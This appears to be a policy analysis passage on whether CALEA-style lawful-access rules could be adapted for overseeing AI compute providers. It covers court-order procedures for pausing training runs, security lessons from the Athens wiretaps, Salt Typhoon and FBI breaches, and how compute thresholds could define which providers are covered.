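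The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are better evidence for the objection, because searching a database the agency already holds takes almost no effort. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law in 2024. The fall suggests that many of the earlier searches were unnecessary and that approval rules can limit how often an agency uses a capability, even when using it is easy. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, warns that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

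Evidence is mixed on whether building a capability leads to broader legal powers. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband in 2005, but the FBI's later plans for internet services did not become law. It is clearer that the equipment itself could exceed legal authority, because dialled digits and packet data could give police more than a pen register order allowed. A compute provider's oversight function should therefore be able to produce only what an order covers, such as one customer's chip-hours, without exposing other customers' usage.

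### What the government can get from a cloud company today

When Congress passed CALEA, judges had been approving wiretaps under a federal statute for about 26 years. An equivalent law for compute would have no such procedure to rely on. Investigators can already get many of a cloud company's records, but current law has no warrant-like procedure for inspecting or halting a training run on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

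The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out accelerators appears to fit that description. What investigators need depends on what they want:

- **A subpoena** is enough for basic account information, such as the customer's name, address and payment details.
- **A court order** based on specific and articulable facts gives access to other records, which would presumably include chip-hours and network logs.
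- **A warrant** based on probable cause is the safest route to the customer's stored files. The Act allows access to some content on less, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that this was unconstitutional for email.

Since 2018, American providers have also had to hand over data they control but store abroad. The Act does not cover a developer that runs a data centre only for its own use, but investigators could serve an ordinary subpoena or warrant on that developer directly.

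These powers are useful when a training run is part of a suspected crime, such as a deliberate breach of export controls. But training a large model is not a crime in itself, so a regulator worried only about the model's abilities could not use them. They also cover only records the provider has kept. When the messaging company Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only when the account was created and when it last connected. A compute provider that did not record utilisation would have no usage records to hand over.

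A wiretap order covers communications, so it can apply to data travelling to or from a data centre but not to the calculations inside a chip. It can require help from a "landlord, custodian or other person", which would include a colocation landlord. Investigators still have to meet the test for a wiretap warrant.

Foreign intelligence law reaches further in some respects. Section 702's original definition of a provider covered companies offering computer processing to the public. In April 2024 Congress expanded it to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that is or could be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and hotels. A colocation landlord with access to its tenants' servers seems to qualify. Goitein objects that the government can now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies.

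Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

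In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to restore the law. One bill would renew it unchanged, while another would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search for Americans' data.

Even a full renewal of section 702 would do little for AI oversight. Agencies might use it to obtain messages or files that a foreign AI company keeps with an American cloud provider. They could not use it to target an American developer, and it gives them no power to stop a training run.

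The government can stop some work in other ways. Sanctions can force an American provider to cut off a named foreign customer, and a judge hearing a lawsuit can order a developer to stop doing something. Neither is designed for deciding within days whether a particular training run is too dangerous to continue.

### What an authorising procedure would need

A judge considering a wiretap compares the evidence with a list of crimes. A judge asked to pause a training run would need a similar list, so Congress would first have to decide what counts as a violation. The list might include renting controlled chips under a false identity, or continuing to train a model after it fails a required safety test. The size of a run alone would not justify stopping it.

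The procedure could then become stricter as the request became more intrusive, as it does for telephones. The thresholds and deadlines below are suggestions.

| Request | Who approves | What the agency must show | When the customer learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | The agency, under published rules | The customer's use exceeds a legal threshold | When signing the contract |
| Detailed readings from one job | A judge | Specific facts suggesting a violation | At the time, unless the judge allows a delay |
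| Pausing a job | A judge | Probable cause of a serious violation, and no adequate alternative | Immediately, with a hearing within three days |
| Emergency pause | A senior official, then a judge within 48 hours | Serious harm is likely before a judge could act | Immediately |

Inspecting code or training data is missing from the table because that duty should fall on the developer.

#### Who asks, and who approves

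Only one agency should be able to make these requests, since few police forces have staff who can assess a training run. FISA has a useful safeguard in requiring the Attorney General to approve an application for individual surveillance before it goes to the court, which makes a senior official answerable for it.

Judicial approval is a reasonable requirement, but it may not filter out many requests. EPIC counts 42 refused wiretap applications and 70,069 authorisations between 1968 and 2018. Prosecutors may have brought only strong cases, or judges may have approved weak ones too readily. We can't tell which from the totals. Judges usually hear only the government's side of a wiretap request, but a pause would not be secret, so the developer could argue against it and the judge could appoint an independent engineer to check the technical evidence. In the United Kingdom, a judge must approve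 even the government's decision to make a company build a capability.

The agency should also have to show that it asked the developer to stop and was refused, or that asking would be too slow or would let the developer move the work elsewhere. Wiretap warrants similarly require a showing that ordinary investigative methods have failed, are unlikely to work, or are too dangerous. A flag from a workload classifier could support a request for more detailed readings, but not a pause.

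#### Who activates the function

Congress could copy section 105 and require one of the provider's employees to carry out every order. The employee would confirm that the order was genuine and identify the right computing job, and the agency would not be able to use the capability remotely. This would be slower than sending a signed command straight to the machines.

The rule would work less well at a data centre owned by an AI developer, because the employee carrying out the order would be stopping the employer's own project. A telephone company usually has no stake in a suspect's calls. An inspector could be present when the employee carries out the order, and delay could be punished with heavy fines. Giving the agency its own off switch would also solve the problem, but it would remove the outside check that section 105 provides.

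#### Who is told, and who audits

The hearing should be quick because a mistaken three-day pause of the 16,000 accelerators in the earlier example would waste about $2.3 million of computing. The pause should end automatically unless the judge extends it after the hearing, and the government should compensate the developer if the agency had no good basis for requesting the pause.

Wiretap reporting is a good starting point for auditing. Judges and prosecutors report separately, so comparing their reports reveals missing ones. In 2025, judges reported 329 wiretaps for which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had no matching data from prosecutors. Some prosecutors may have delayed their reports to protect continuing investigations. A compute law could add a third record by requiring providers to log every use of a function and send the log directly to an independent auditor. The published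 totals should include routine requests for chip-hours as well as pauses. Otherwise, the easiest power to use would go uncounted, as most pen registers do in the wiretap reports.

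## Security risks of built-in access

Critics of CALEA object that any access point the law requires is also a target. If a carrier can secretly copy a customer's calls for the police, someone who breaks into the carrier may be able to copy them too. Court orders, employee checks and audits restrain people who follow the rules, but they do much less against an intruder who takes control of the equipment.

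Hackers can also break into a telephone network that has no wiretap function, so the strength of the objection depends on how much easier or more harmful the function makes a break-in.

*CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) argues that companies will probably protect wiretap functions badly. When the FCC extended CALEA to internet telephone services, Landau and two other computer scientists, Steve Bellovin and Matt Blaze, pointed out that the companies providing these services don't need wiretap software for their ordinary business, so they have little reason to pay for a very secure version. Few friendly outsiders examine the software, and a spy who finds a flaw in it will not report it. Congressional testimony on encryption, *Before the United States House of Representatives* (2016), also warned that security testing is harder when a feature is normally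 used secretly.

### The Athens wiretaps

The clearest example comes from Greece. CALEA did not apply there, but according to Landau, the switches had a wiretapping interface that met European specifications modelled on CALEA's requirements.

*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary depositions. The mobile company Vodafone Greece used switches made by Ericsson, whose wiretap system had two parts. One part, inside the switch, copied calls. The other was a management program in which employees entered each request, so an auditor could compare the requests with the wiretaps running. Vodafone had not bought the wiretap option, but a software upgrade in early 2003 included the copying part anyway. Its switches could therefore tap calls, but they lacked the program that would have recorded who asked for a tap.

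In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three of the switches. The software directly controlled the part of each switch that copies calls, and sent a copy of each tapped call to a set of "shadow" mobile phones. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. They could turn off the command log by typing six spaces after an ordinary command.

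On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. Ericsson investigated the fault and told Vodafone about the hidden software on March 4. Vodafone removed it four days later, which probably warned the intruders before anyone could trace the shadow phones. The company then lost much of the remaining evidence. An upgrade wiped access logs, staff destroyed old visitor books on schedule, and the switches kept their command logs for only five days. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

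By 2007 nobody had established who the intruders were, whether an insider helped them, or how many calls they heard or recorded. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a report listed by the podcast Darknet Diaries, but the warrant does not prove that the suspect was involved.

The case is strong evidence for the objection because the intruders used the wiretap function itself. It is less clear how much the function helped them, since they wrote about 6,500 lines of code and altered a running switch without being noticed for months. They might have written their own program to copy calls too.

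### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) states that the group broke into at least eight American communications companies, in a campaign that affected dozens of countries and became public in September 2024. The hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, Senator Maria Cantwell puts the number of American companies at nine or more.

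Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers took customers' call records and got into the private communications of what officials called "a limited number of individuals". They were able to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 presidential campaign. In December 2024 officials still did not know how many Americans the intrusions had affected. Cantwell says the companies have not proved that the hackers are gone.

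The hackers also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. An FBI official confirmed this in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), and in April 2025 the FBI said the hackers had copied some of the information in those systems.

People still disagree about whether the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or found them only once inside. Cantwell says these systems "became an open door for Chinese intelligence". Landau wrote in November 2024 that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA, but acknowledged that no technical details were available. Officials told The Record that early news reports were wrong to describe the wiretap system as the hackers' focus, and that it was "one of several targets". They also said the hackers probably entered different companies in different ways.

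A policy brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes another route the hackers may have used. A congressional committee found that China Mobile International's network had connected 192 times to servers linked to the group in the three days before the attack became public. But investigators had been looking into the intrusions since late spring or early summer, so this September traffic is weak evidence of how the hackers first got in.

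The officials' account fits the public evidence better than Cantwell's. Poor general security probably let the hackers in, and the wiretap systems then gave them something unusually valuable to steal. As CSIS's *Communications Networks Safety and Security* points out, a list of wiretap targets shows a foreign government which of its agents the United States has detected. That government can also infer that agents missing from the list may still be safe.

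Any company that receives many surveillance orders has to keep track of them, so lists of targets would exist even without CALEA. Landau cites a 2013 report that Chinese hackers had accessed a database of surveillance targets at Google, whose main services CALEA did not cover. Landau suspects that CALEA made such lists easier to steal by encouraging central storage, automation and delivery over the internet, but presents this as likely, not established.

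### Blaze's testimony and the reply

Blaze, a professor at Georgetown University, testified against CALEA before a House subcommittee on April 2, 2025. Blaze argued that breaking into a carrier's network is now much like any other computer intrusion, yet the law still requires a wiretap interface in every switch. In written testimony quoted by Schneier on Security, Blaze wrote that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable". The Washington Times (2025) reported the stronger claim that CALEA had made the Salt Typhoon hack possible.

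In *Matt Blaze*, Muffett quotes two changes that Blaze proposed as a minimum. First, carriers' wiretap systems should undergo rigorous security testing, repeated whenever the carriers add new equipment or services. Second, the wiretap capability should be off by default, rather than enabled even where no wiretap is running. Muffett thinks the second proposal still leaves too much risk.

The usual reply is that the carriers' security was poor. CyberScoop reported that the hackers relied on weak passwords, a lack of multifactor authentication (which requires proof of identity beyond a password), and flaws that had been public for years. If so, repealing CALEA would not have kept them out.

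This is a good answer to the claim that CALEA caused the intrusions, but not to the objection itself. A secret wiretap function is unsafe at a company that manages its passwords badly. The law included few checks for such weaknesses. Landau met FCC staff in 2011 and found that they had never considered requiring security tests of CALEA switches. The National Security Agency did test switches that manufacturers wanted to sell to the Defense Department, and a former technical director told Landau that it had found security problems in every one.

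### The FBI's own systems

Securing the carriers would not protect information after they send it to the government. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its own networks. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) reported for CNN in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* that the bureau used the affected system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants.

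Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the system stored pen register data and that the intruders probably saw the phone numbers of surveillance targets. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that, according to a notice to Congress, the intruders had used the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor to get past the FBI's controls. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm, and CNN found no clear connection to Salt Typhoon.

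The FBI suffered other breaches later in the year, but they are weaker evidence about wiretap systems. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a September theft of staff information. In November, hackers got into a database that police use to track wanted people and stolen property (DiMolfetta, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*, 2026).

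### Does CALEA require carriers to secure their networks?

On January 15, 2025, the FCC ruled that Section 105 of CALEA obliges carriers to prevent unauthorised interceptions, including by foreign hackers. It based this on the section's requirement that a carrier "shall ensure" that interceptions in its switching premises happen only with lawful authorisation. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication and fixing known flaws. These measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder can enter through an ordinary office system and move from there towards the switches. The privacy group EPIC supported the ruling.

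Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw its ruling on section 105 of CALEA, and the agency, under new leadership, did so on November 20, 2025. The FCC now said that section 105 applies only at the switching premises, and only to communications intercepted as they happen, not to stored data. It also said it could not enforce the ruling without first making rules, because CALEA leaves enforcement of the statute itself to the courts. It called the ruling vague and said it would burden carriers with the same requirements even though they face very different risks. Carriers had meanwhile promised to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats.

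Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the words "shall ensure" do create a security duty, and that voluntary promises leave no standard for judging a carrier after the next breach. She had proposed continuing the effort through a normal rulemaking with public comment, which would have answered the complaint about procedure, but the majority declined.

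The majority has the better argument about the words "switching premises", which are hard to read as covering a whole company. Its claim that the ruling would have been ineffective is less convincing because, according to the same order, the hackers used publicly known flaws, and fixing known flaws was one of the measures the ruling called for.

Because of the distinction between live and stored data, section 105 as the FCC currently reads it would apparently not cover the theft of a stored list of wiretap targets, which may be the most damaging thing an intruder can take from a wiretap system. A compute law should therefore state the security duty separately, apply it to stored records and to every system that can access the oversight functions, and name the agency that enforces it.

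### What an intruder would gain from a compute provider

A large compute provider is already a target because customers keep model weights on its machines. The training run in the earlier example, with 16,000 accelerators running for 60 days, uses about 23 million chip-hours, which cost $46 million at $2 an hour. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that cost and the cost of the research and failed attempts behind the run. Even the weights of a model as large as Llama 3 405B fit on a single disk.

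The table sets each oversight function against that existing danger.

| Function | What an intruder could gain | Risk added by a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity records | Names, owners and payment details, useful for fraud or espionage | Small at one provider, which already holds most of them; larger if a central body pools them |
| Usage totals | Evidence of who is training a large model, and when | Small, because billing systems already show it |
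| Detailed power or chip readings | Clues to a model's design, and possibly its weights | Moderate to large if the provider would not otherwise store them |
| Location reports | A map of where large numbers of chips are | Small for a cloud company; larger for a manufacturer collecting reports worldwide |
| Attestation keys | The ability to forge a chip's signed statements | Small for one chip; large for a manufacturer's master key |
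| Shutdown control | The ability to stop customers' work | Small with existing account tools; very large with one remote switch for many sites |

The security objection is fairly weak for identity records and usage totals. An intruder who can read everything a provider stores would probably take the weights first. Confidential computing can protect the weights while leaving customer records exposed, which strengthens the objection somewhat, but providers would keep those records even without a mandate.

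The main risk from stolen attestation keys is false assurance. A developer could use a forged statement to claim that it had run an approved program when it had run another. Customers who send their data or weights only to machines that pass attestation would face a more direct danger, since a forged pass could persuade them to send the files to an impostor. Nvidia already offers attestation, so this risk exists today, but a law that relied on attestation would make the keys more valuable.

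A shutdown control creates a different risk, because an intruder could use it to cause damage without stealing anything. Someone who takes over a provider's administrative accounts can already suspend customers, so a mandate that only required staff to practise stopping one job would add little risk. However, a standard remote command that worked at every provider would let a single break-in stop services across the country, and a hostile government might gain access and wait for a crisis to use it. Security is therefore another reason to have the provider's staff carry out shutdowns rather than require a remote switch.

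Unlike wiretapping, compute oversight can mostly be done openly, so someone who steals a list of providers' chip-hour reports would not learn of a secret investigation. Providers can also let outsiders test the oversight functions without exposing an investigation. The exceptions are requests that a judge has allowed the agency to keep secret for a time, which providers should store separately.

### Matching safeguards to risks

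Keeping a function **off by default** protects against an intruder who would otherwise find it ready to use. In the Athens case, nobody at Vodafone was using the wiretap code, but it was installed and the intruders switched it on, which shows that "off" has to mean more than unused. A shutdown tool, for example, could have no network connection until an employee physically attaches it. That would be fast enough for a one-day deadline but perhaps not for an emergency. This safeguard does not suit metering, which has to run all the time.

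**Two-person activation**, which Landau recommends along with physical security tokens, protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen password. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of obtaining any one employee's credentials in a year, and the two thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 0.01 percent. But one break-in may expose both passwords, so each employee should have a separate physical token. The machines that carry out the order also need to check both approvals. In Athens the intruders bypassed the management program, so an approval step in that program would not have stopped them. Each approval should cover one named job, so that an intruder who steals it cannot stop a whole data centre.

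**Logging** helps a company discover misuse and identify who did it. Bellovin's *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) treats logging and sound procedures as the first lesson of the Athens wiretapping. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer, so that an intruder who controls the switch cannot also edit the logs. For the same reason, a compute provider should send its log entries to the independent auditor immediately. The auditor should keep them for years, since a careful intruder can stay hidden for much longer than five days.

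Outside testing is the best defense against the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon exploited, because a competent tester looks for old flaws and weak passwords first. Landau wants testers to attack wiretap systems before anyone uses them and to keep doing so afterwards. The tests should cover the provider's office systems as well as the oversight functions.

None of these measures at the provider protects information a regulator has already collected. The FBI breach is a reason to send the regulator only totals, to have the regulator delete them when it no longer needs them, and to test its systems as strictly as the providers'.

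## Which providers a mandate should cover

Every company under a mandate has to build the required functions, test them and secure them against intruders, which is a reason to cover no more companies than necessary. But if Congress leaves out the wrong companies, developers can move their work to them. CALEA handled this by naming a type of business, the telecommunications carrier, and letting the FCC add other businesses to that category.

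### CALEA's definition of a carrier

The U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* defines a telecommunications carrier as a company that transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire". A common carrier serves any member of the public who pays. The definition also covers mobile phone companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 1999 the FCC read the definition to include cable companies and electric utilities that sold telecommunications to the public, as well as resellers of other carriers' services. The FCC did not include internet service providers.

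Under CALEA, a company is not a carrier "insofar as" it provides information services, which means offering to store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications link. The statute lists electronic publishing and messaging as examples. That wording lets a company be a carrier for some of its business and exempt for the rest. For example, a telephone company must be able to intercept a call while redirecting it to voice mail, but CALEA does not cover the stored message.

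A company that rents out accelerators sells storage and processing over a network, which is almost exactly what CALEA's exclusion describes. CALEA therefore does not cover compute providers, and a compute mandate would need its own definition of covered providers.

CALEA also lets the FCC extend coverage to new technology. The FCC can treat a company as a carrier if its transmission or switching service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and covering the company is in the public interest. The FCC can also exempt whole classes of carriers after consulting the Attorney General.

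### How the FCC reached broadband and internet telephony

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and internet telephony, known as voice over Internet Protocol or VoIP. The FCC had never used the replacement clause before. In its 2005 order, the FCC broke the clause into three tests:

1. **The company provides switching or transmission.** The FCC counted internet routers as switching equipment. It rejected the argument that "switching" could only mean what telephone switches did in 1994.
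2. **The service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service.** The FCC asked what an individual subscriber had used the telephone line for, not how many subscribers had given it up. In 1994 the line carried calls and also connected people to the internet by dial-up. VoIP replaced the first use and broadband the second.
3. **Coverage is in the public interest.** The FCC considered competition, new technology, and public safety and national security. It reasoned that covering all broadband providers would treat competitors equally and stop criminals from moving to a less regulated service.

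The order covered VoIP only if users could both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them. If a service met that condition, the order covered all its calls, including those that never touched the telephone network. The FCC had first proposed distinguishing "managed" from "non-managed" VoIP, but dropped the distinction because commenters convinced the agency that nobody could apply it. Checking whether a service connects to the telephone network is much easier.

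The FCC covered both broadband and VoIP companies partly because neither had all the information police might need. A broadband company carries the packets of an internet call but probably doesn't know that the customer has set up call forwarding.

### The court's decision and the dissent

Education groups and others challenged the order. Their best argument relied on the FCC's earlier decisions. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the FCC had classified cable broadband as purely an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld that classification in 2005. CALEA exempts information services and defines them almost identically, so the challengers argued that broadband had to be exempt from CALEA.

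Two of the three judges disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle wrote that the 1996 Act has no replacement clause and excludes information services altogether, whereas CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide such services. CALEA could therefore cover the part of a broadband service that moves data and exempt the part that stores email or hosts websites. The court found CALEA ambiguous and the FCC's interpretation reasonable, which was enough under the law at the time, whether or not that interpretation was the best one.

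Judge Harry Edwards dissented, calling the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". By definition, companies deliver information services "via telecommunications", so Edwards argued that if the FCC could split off and regulate the telecommunications part of every such service, the exemption would be "an empty set". He would have let the FCC cover VoIP, which does the same job as a telephone, but thought the agency needed a new statute to cover broadband. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006) reports that Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also objected to the ruling, saying it stretched a law for the telephone system of 1994 to cover the internet of 2006.

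The legislative history supports both sides. The House committee wrote that CALEA did not cover internet service providers, but also that it covered the transmission of an email and exempted only its storage. Because the evidence was mixed, deference to the FCC probably decided the case. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so an agency trying something similar would have a weaker legal case unless Congress had clearly given it the power. A compute statute should therefore state what the agency may add to the definition and which exclusions it may not narrow.

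### Private networks and messaging apps

CALEA exempts private networks. A university can run a network that connects its members to one another and to a shared library without making it tappable, but whoever provides the facilities that connect it to the internet must make those facilities tappable. Universities feared that the FCC would later extend the duty throughout their networks, but the court called a challenge on that ground premature because the FCC's order expressly excluded private networks. The FCC also left out businesses that buy broadband and pass it on to their customers, such as cafés, because their broadband suppliers were already covered.

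CALEA exempts private networks. The AI equivalent is a cluster that a developer owns and uses only for its own models, so if Congress copied the exemption, it would exempt some of the sites that matter most.

CALEA does not cover messaging apps because the statute classifies electronic messaging as an information service. It also does not cover internet calls between users of an app that has no connection to the telephone network. The replacement clause is flexible, but it compares new services with a 1994 telephone line, and many later services do things a telephone line never did. A compute definition based on today's cloud contracts could become outdated in the same way.

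### One deadline, and help for small carriers

The FCC gave all newly covered companies until May 14, 2007 to comply. It refused to set later dates for small carriers, partly because criminals might move to networks that had more time.

Small carriers could instead hire a trusted third party, a contractor that processes wiretap orders, manages the interception remotely and delivers the results to the police. In one version, the carrier's own equipment separates the call data from the content and the contractor collects both. In the other, the contractor receives everything and passes on only what the order covers. In both cases, the carrier remains legally responsible if a wiretap fails or exposes a customer's private communications.

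A small compute provider could similarly hire a contractor to check customers' identities and produce usage totals. Contractors are less suitable for stopping jobs, because a contractor that could shut down machines at fifty providers would be as dangerous as a remote switch for many sites.

### Six kinds of company and four definitions

A compute mandate could cover large clouds such as Microsoft and Amazon, specialised AI clouds that mainly rent out accelerators, and resellers that rent out machines they rent from a larger cloud. It could also cover colocation landlords, developers that run their own clusters, and data centres that American companies operate abroad.

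A law could define the companies it covers by:

- **service sold**, meaning that the company rents computing to others;
- **chips held**, meaning that it owns more than a set number of accelerators;
- **computing rate**, meaning that it operates a connected cluster above a set number of operations per second;
- **electrical power**, meaning that it runs a building that can supply computers with more than a set number of megawatts.

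| Company | Service sold | Chips held | Computing rate | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialised AI cloud | Yes | If large enough | If it has a large cluster | Only if it runs the building |
| Reseller | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colocation landlord | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developer with its own cluster | No | Yes | Yes | If it runs the building |
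| Foreign site of an American company | If the law applies abroad | If the law counts chips worldwide | If the law applies abroad | If the law applies abroad |

Defining providers by the service they sell is closest to CALEA's approach. This definition covers resellers, which may be the only companies that know who the final customer is. But without a minimum size, it would also cover thousands of ordinary web hosts, and it would miss developers that supply their own compute.

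Counting chips is simple, but it treats slow and fast chips alike. A rule that counted only GPUs would also miss most of Google's capacity. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips of its own design called TPUs. A company could easily avoid a rule that covered only owners if it could put its chips in a separate firm and lease them back, so the definition should cover anyone who owns or operates the chips.

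Computing rate matches the risk best because it measures how quickly a site could train a large model. Electrical power is easier to check from outside because utilities meter it, but a power threshold would also cover data centres that do no AI work.

### What 10²⁰ operations per second means

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, used a computing rate of 10²⁰ operations per second to decide which clusters companies had to report. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used the same number. As reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that:

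- are linked, directly or through one another, by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second;
- have a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second";
- can be used to train AI.

To find how many accelerators that takes, divide the threshold by the peak rate of one chip. For Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 accelerators

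SB 1047's definition did not specify a number format, which heavily affects the answer. The table compares the H100 with the B300, using Nvidia's approximate ratings for the B300 in eight-chip servers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 percent.

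| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 50,500 |
| B300, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 44,000 |
| B300, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 22,000 |
| B300, 4-bit | 1.35 × 10¹⁶ | 7,400 |

The same threshold could thus mean 101,000 accelerators or 7,400. A company that wanted to avoid coverage would count 16-bit operations, while a regulator could argue that a "theoretical maximum" means the fastest format the chip supports. Nvidia also advertises H100 rates twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, and using those rates would halve the H100 counts again. A statute or standard should specify one format and whether these higher rates count.

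The threshold also fits awkwardly with SB 1047's other main number, 10²⁶ operations, which was part of the bill's test for a covered model. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.40 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

But a smaller cluster could do the same work more slowly. The 16,000 accelerators in the earlier example have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, less than a sixth of the threshold, yet they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about six months. A developer willing to take 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist think most would accept, would need about 5,300 H100s.

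A law meant to cover every site that could train such a model would therefore need a threshold nearer 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That would cover many more companies, and most of their clusters would never run such a job. One compromise is to require identity records and usage totals above the lower threshold, and the ability to stop a single job only above the higher one.

Because of the requirement for fast links, a company could also avoid the mandate by keeping several clusters just under the threshold and connecting them with slower networking. The law should therefore set a second threshold for the total computing capacity a company operates across all its sites, including those of its subsidiaries.

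#### The same threshold in megawatts

The Decoder's report put the world's AI chips at over 15 million H100 equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of 101,000 H100 equivalents would draw about 67 megawatts.

As chips become more efficient, a company can run more and more computing while staying below a fixed 67-megawatt threshold, whereas a fixed threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second covers smaller and smaller groups of chips. Power is therefore better suited to finding undeclared sites than to defining which providers the law covers.

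### Would a rule for rented computing miss the largest clusters?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter puts their share at about two-thirds, so the exact figure is uncertain, but ownership is clearly concentrated.

Google uses its chips for its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, as Epoch AI explains. A law that copied CALEA's "insofar as" wording and applied only to rented computing would cover Google's work for customers but not the training of its own Gemini models. It would also leave out the computing Meta uses for its own models. Heim and colleagues avoid this gap by counting any legal entity that owns and operates data centres as a provider, whoever uses them.

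OpenAI and Anthropic have depended almost entirely on the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, so a rule for rented computing would have covered most of their work, but that is changing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that both were interested in owning computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. In November, Klein (2026) wrote in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers", the industry's term for the largest data-centre operators.

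A rule limited to rented computing would therefore miss a large share of advanced AI development now, and probably a larger share later. It could also speed up the shift away from renting by giving developers another reason to own their machines. The ownership figures cannot show exactly how much development the rule would miss, because they do not separate a company's own use of its machines from its customers' use.

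The sites would not be hard to find. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July more than 60 of the largest AI data centres were operating or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents. The average site has almost 200,000, which is about twice the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second when calculated with 16-bit numbers. A regulator could keep a complete list of sites this large, which the FCC never managed to do for telephone carriers.

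#### Sites abroad

For now, a provider's location matters less than its ownership. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A law that applied only on American soil would reach that 72 percent. The remaining 18 percent or so is in other countries, and American companies operate some of it.

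If the law left those foreign sites out, an American company could avoid it by training its models abroad, but applying the law there could conflict with local law. For foreign sites, Congress could start by requiring identity records and usage totals, which the provider's American headquarters can normally produce, and leave shutdown to agreements with the host governments.

### A definition for compute

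The main duties should fall on any company that owns or operates a connected cluster above a set computing rate, whether it rents the machines out or uses them itself. This covers large cloud providers, the bigger specialised cloud providers and developers with their own clusters.

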